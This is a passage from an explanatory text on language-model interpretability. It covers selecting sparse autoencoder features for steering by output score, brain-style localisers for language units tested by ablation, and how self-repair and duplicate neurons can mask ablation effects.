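Researchers steer a model by amplifying a feature so that the model writes about a chosen concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked which features work for this. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. To calculate the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read a neutral prompt, and found the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in:

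(1 − r/V) p

They calculated both scores for 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

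The first feature does not work for making the model write about the word "primary", but its tuning still predicted its effect quite well. If the feature represents that the previous word was "primary", the natural continuation is "school", which is what the model produced. The output score is close to zero because it counts only the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, and a word that has just appeared is rarely the right next word. A low output score therefore rules out one kind of effect, but the feature may still affect the model's output through later layers.

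Arad and colleagues then steered with only the features that had high output scores. In their first test, this roughly doubled how often the model produced the promoted tokens, while discarding features at random did not help. But the output score measures whether amplifying a feature promotes those tokens, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

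| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores AxBench reported. Compared with their own repetition, choosing features by output score multiplied the result by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Discarding a feature also discards the concept it was meant to produce, so the remaining concepts may have been easier to produce. The results still support choosing features for steering by their measured effects as well as by the text that activates them.

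### Language units found with a brain-imaging contrast

Selecting units by their responses has also worked well. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a functional localiser, which compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same contrast on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the residual stream after each block, treating each coordinate as a unit. A Llama model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per block has 131,072 such units. They then ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for made-up words.

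The researchers ablated the top-ranked units in ten models and tested them on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. Ablating the top 0.125%, or about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. When they ablated 1% of the units and asked for a continuation of "The quick brown fox", models that had lost random units still wrote about jumping over a lazy animal, while models that had lost the top-ranked units produced gibberish.

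The contrast found units that the models depended on, even though it used no information about the units' effects. Luo and colleagues had seen little difference between excluding strongly tuned units and excluding random units from their decoder. Here, the models had to perform with their existing readout, and the random sets contained none of the top-ranked units.

The damage does not show that the units are specific to language, because a model that writes gibberish would fail any test that requires written answers, including arithmetic. The top-ranked units are also likely to be more active than average when the model reads sentences, so zeroing them may remove more activity than zeroing random units. Zeroing a control group of units with the same average activity would show how much of the damage depends on the preference for sentences.

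*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* reports a more specific effect of removing selected neurons in Llama 3.

Ablating the neurons that this 2025 paper identifies as key to a part of speech changed the part of speech in 22% of cases for nouns and 59% for adjectives, with verbs and adverbs in between. Ablating random neurons changed it in less than 5% of cases.

### Where the contrast failed

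AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three models and for beliefs in only four.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for reasoning about beliefs, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then ablated the 1% of units with the highest activation, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%.

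Ablating the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest units reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top units or random ones. Ablating units from the mathematics localiser reduced accuracy on the questions about beliefs more than ablating units from the belief localiser did.

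The two studies may have reached different results because they used different contrasts. Sentences and non-words differ in nearly everything that a language model processes, whereas the two kinds of story require almost the same reading and reasoning. Twenty stories are also a small sample for ranking many thousands of units. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

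A simpler explanation for the harm from ablating the lowest units may be that some of them have large negative values, so setting them to zero is a big change. Coordinates of the residual stream can be negative, and a ranking that took the sign into account would put the most negative ones lowest. Ranking the units by distance from zero would test this.

### Self-repair

A weak effect of ablation can also be misleading because later components of a language model partly compensate for the loss. This compensation, called self-repair, occurs when researchers ablate an attention head, for example.

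Suppression neurons can cause this. Suppose a head adds 4 to the correct token's score, other components add 2, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever score has built up.

| Condition | Score before the neuron | Neuron's contribution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Head lesioned | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Head silenced | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The head contributed 4 to the score, but the lesion lowers the final score by only 2 because the later neuron subtracts less when the score is lower. Silencing the head prevents this change and shows the full contribution of 4. If the neuron subtracted 90% of the score instead of half, the lesion would lower the final score by only 0.4.

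The rescaling before the logits can have a similar effect. Removing a component often reduces the spread of the residual stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions of the remaining components.

Self-repair would bias a comparison between selected and random units if it reduced the two effects by different proportions. This could happen because suppression neurons respond to particular sets of tokens, so they may compensate more for the loss of a unit that promotes one of those sets than for the loss of a random unit. A lesion would then understate the importance of the units that researchers chose for their tuning. The large effect that AlKhamissi and colleagues found is convincing partly because it appeared despite any compensation, while the lack of an effect in the belief and mathematics tests is weaker evidence that the selected units do nothing.

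Near-duplicate neurons cause a separate problem. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, and several neurons for each of many words. As in the agent with two copies of one unit, removing any one duplicate may leave the model's answer unchanged even if the others do not react, so researchers need to remove several together.
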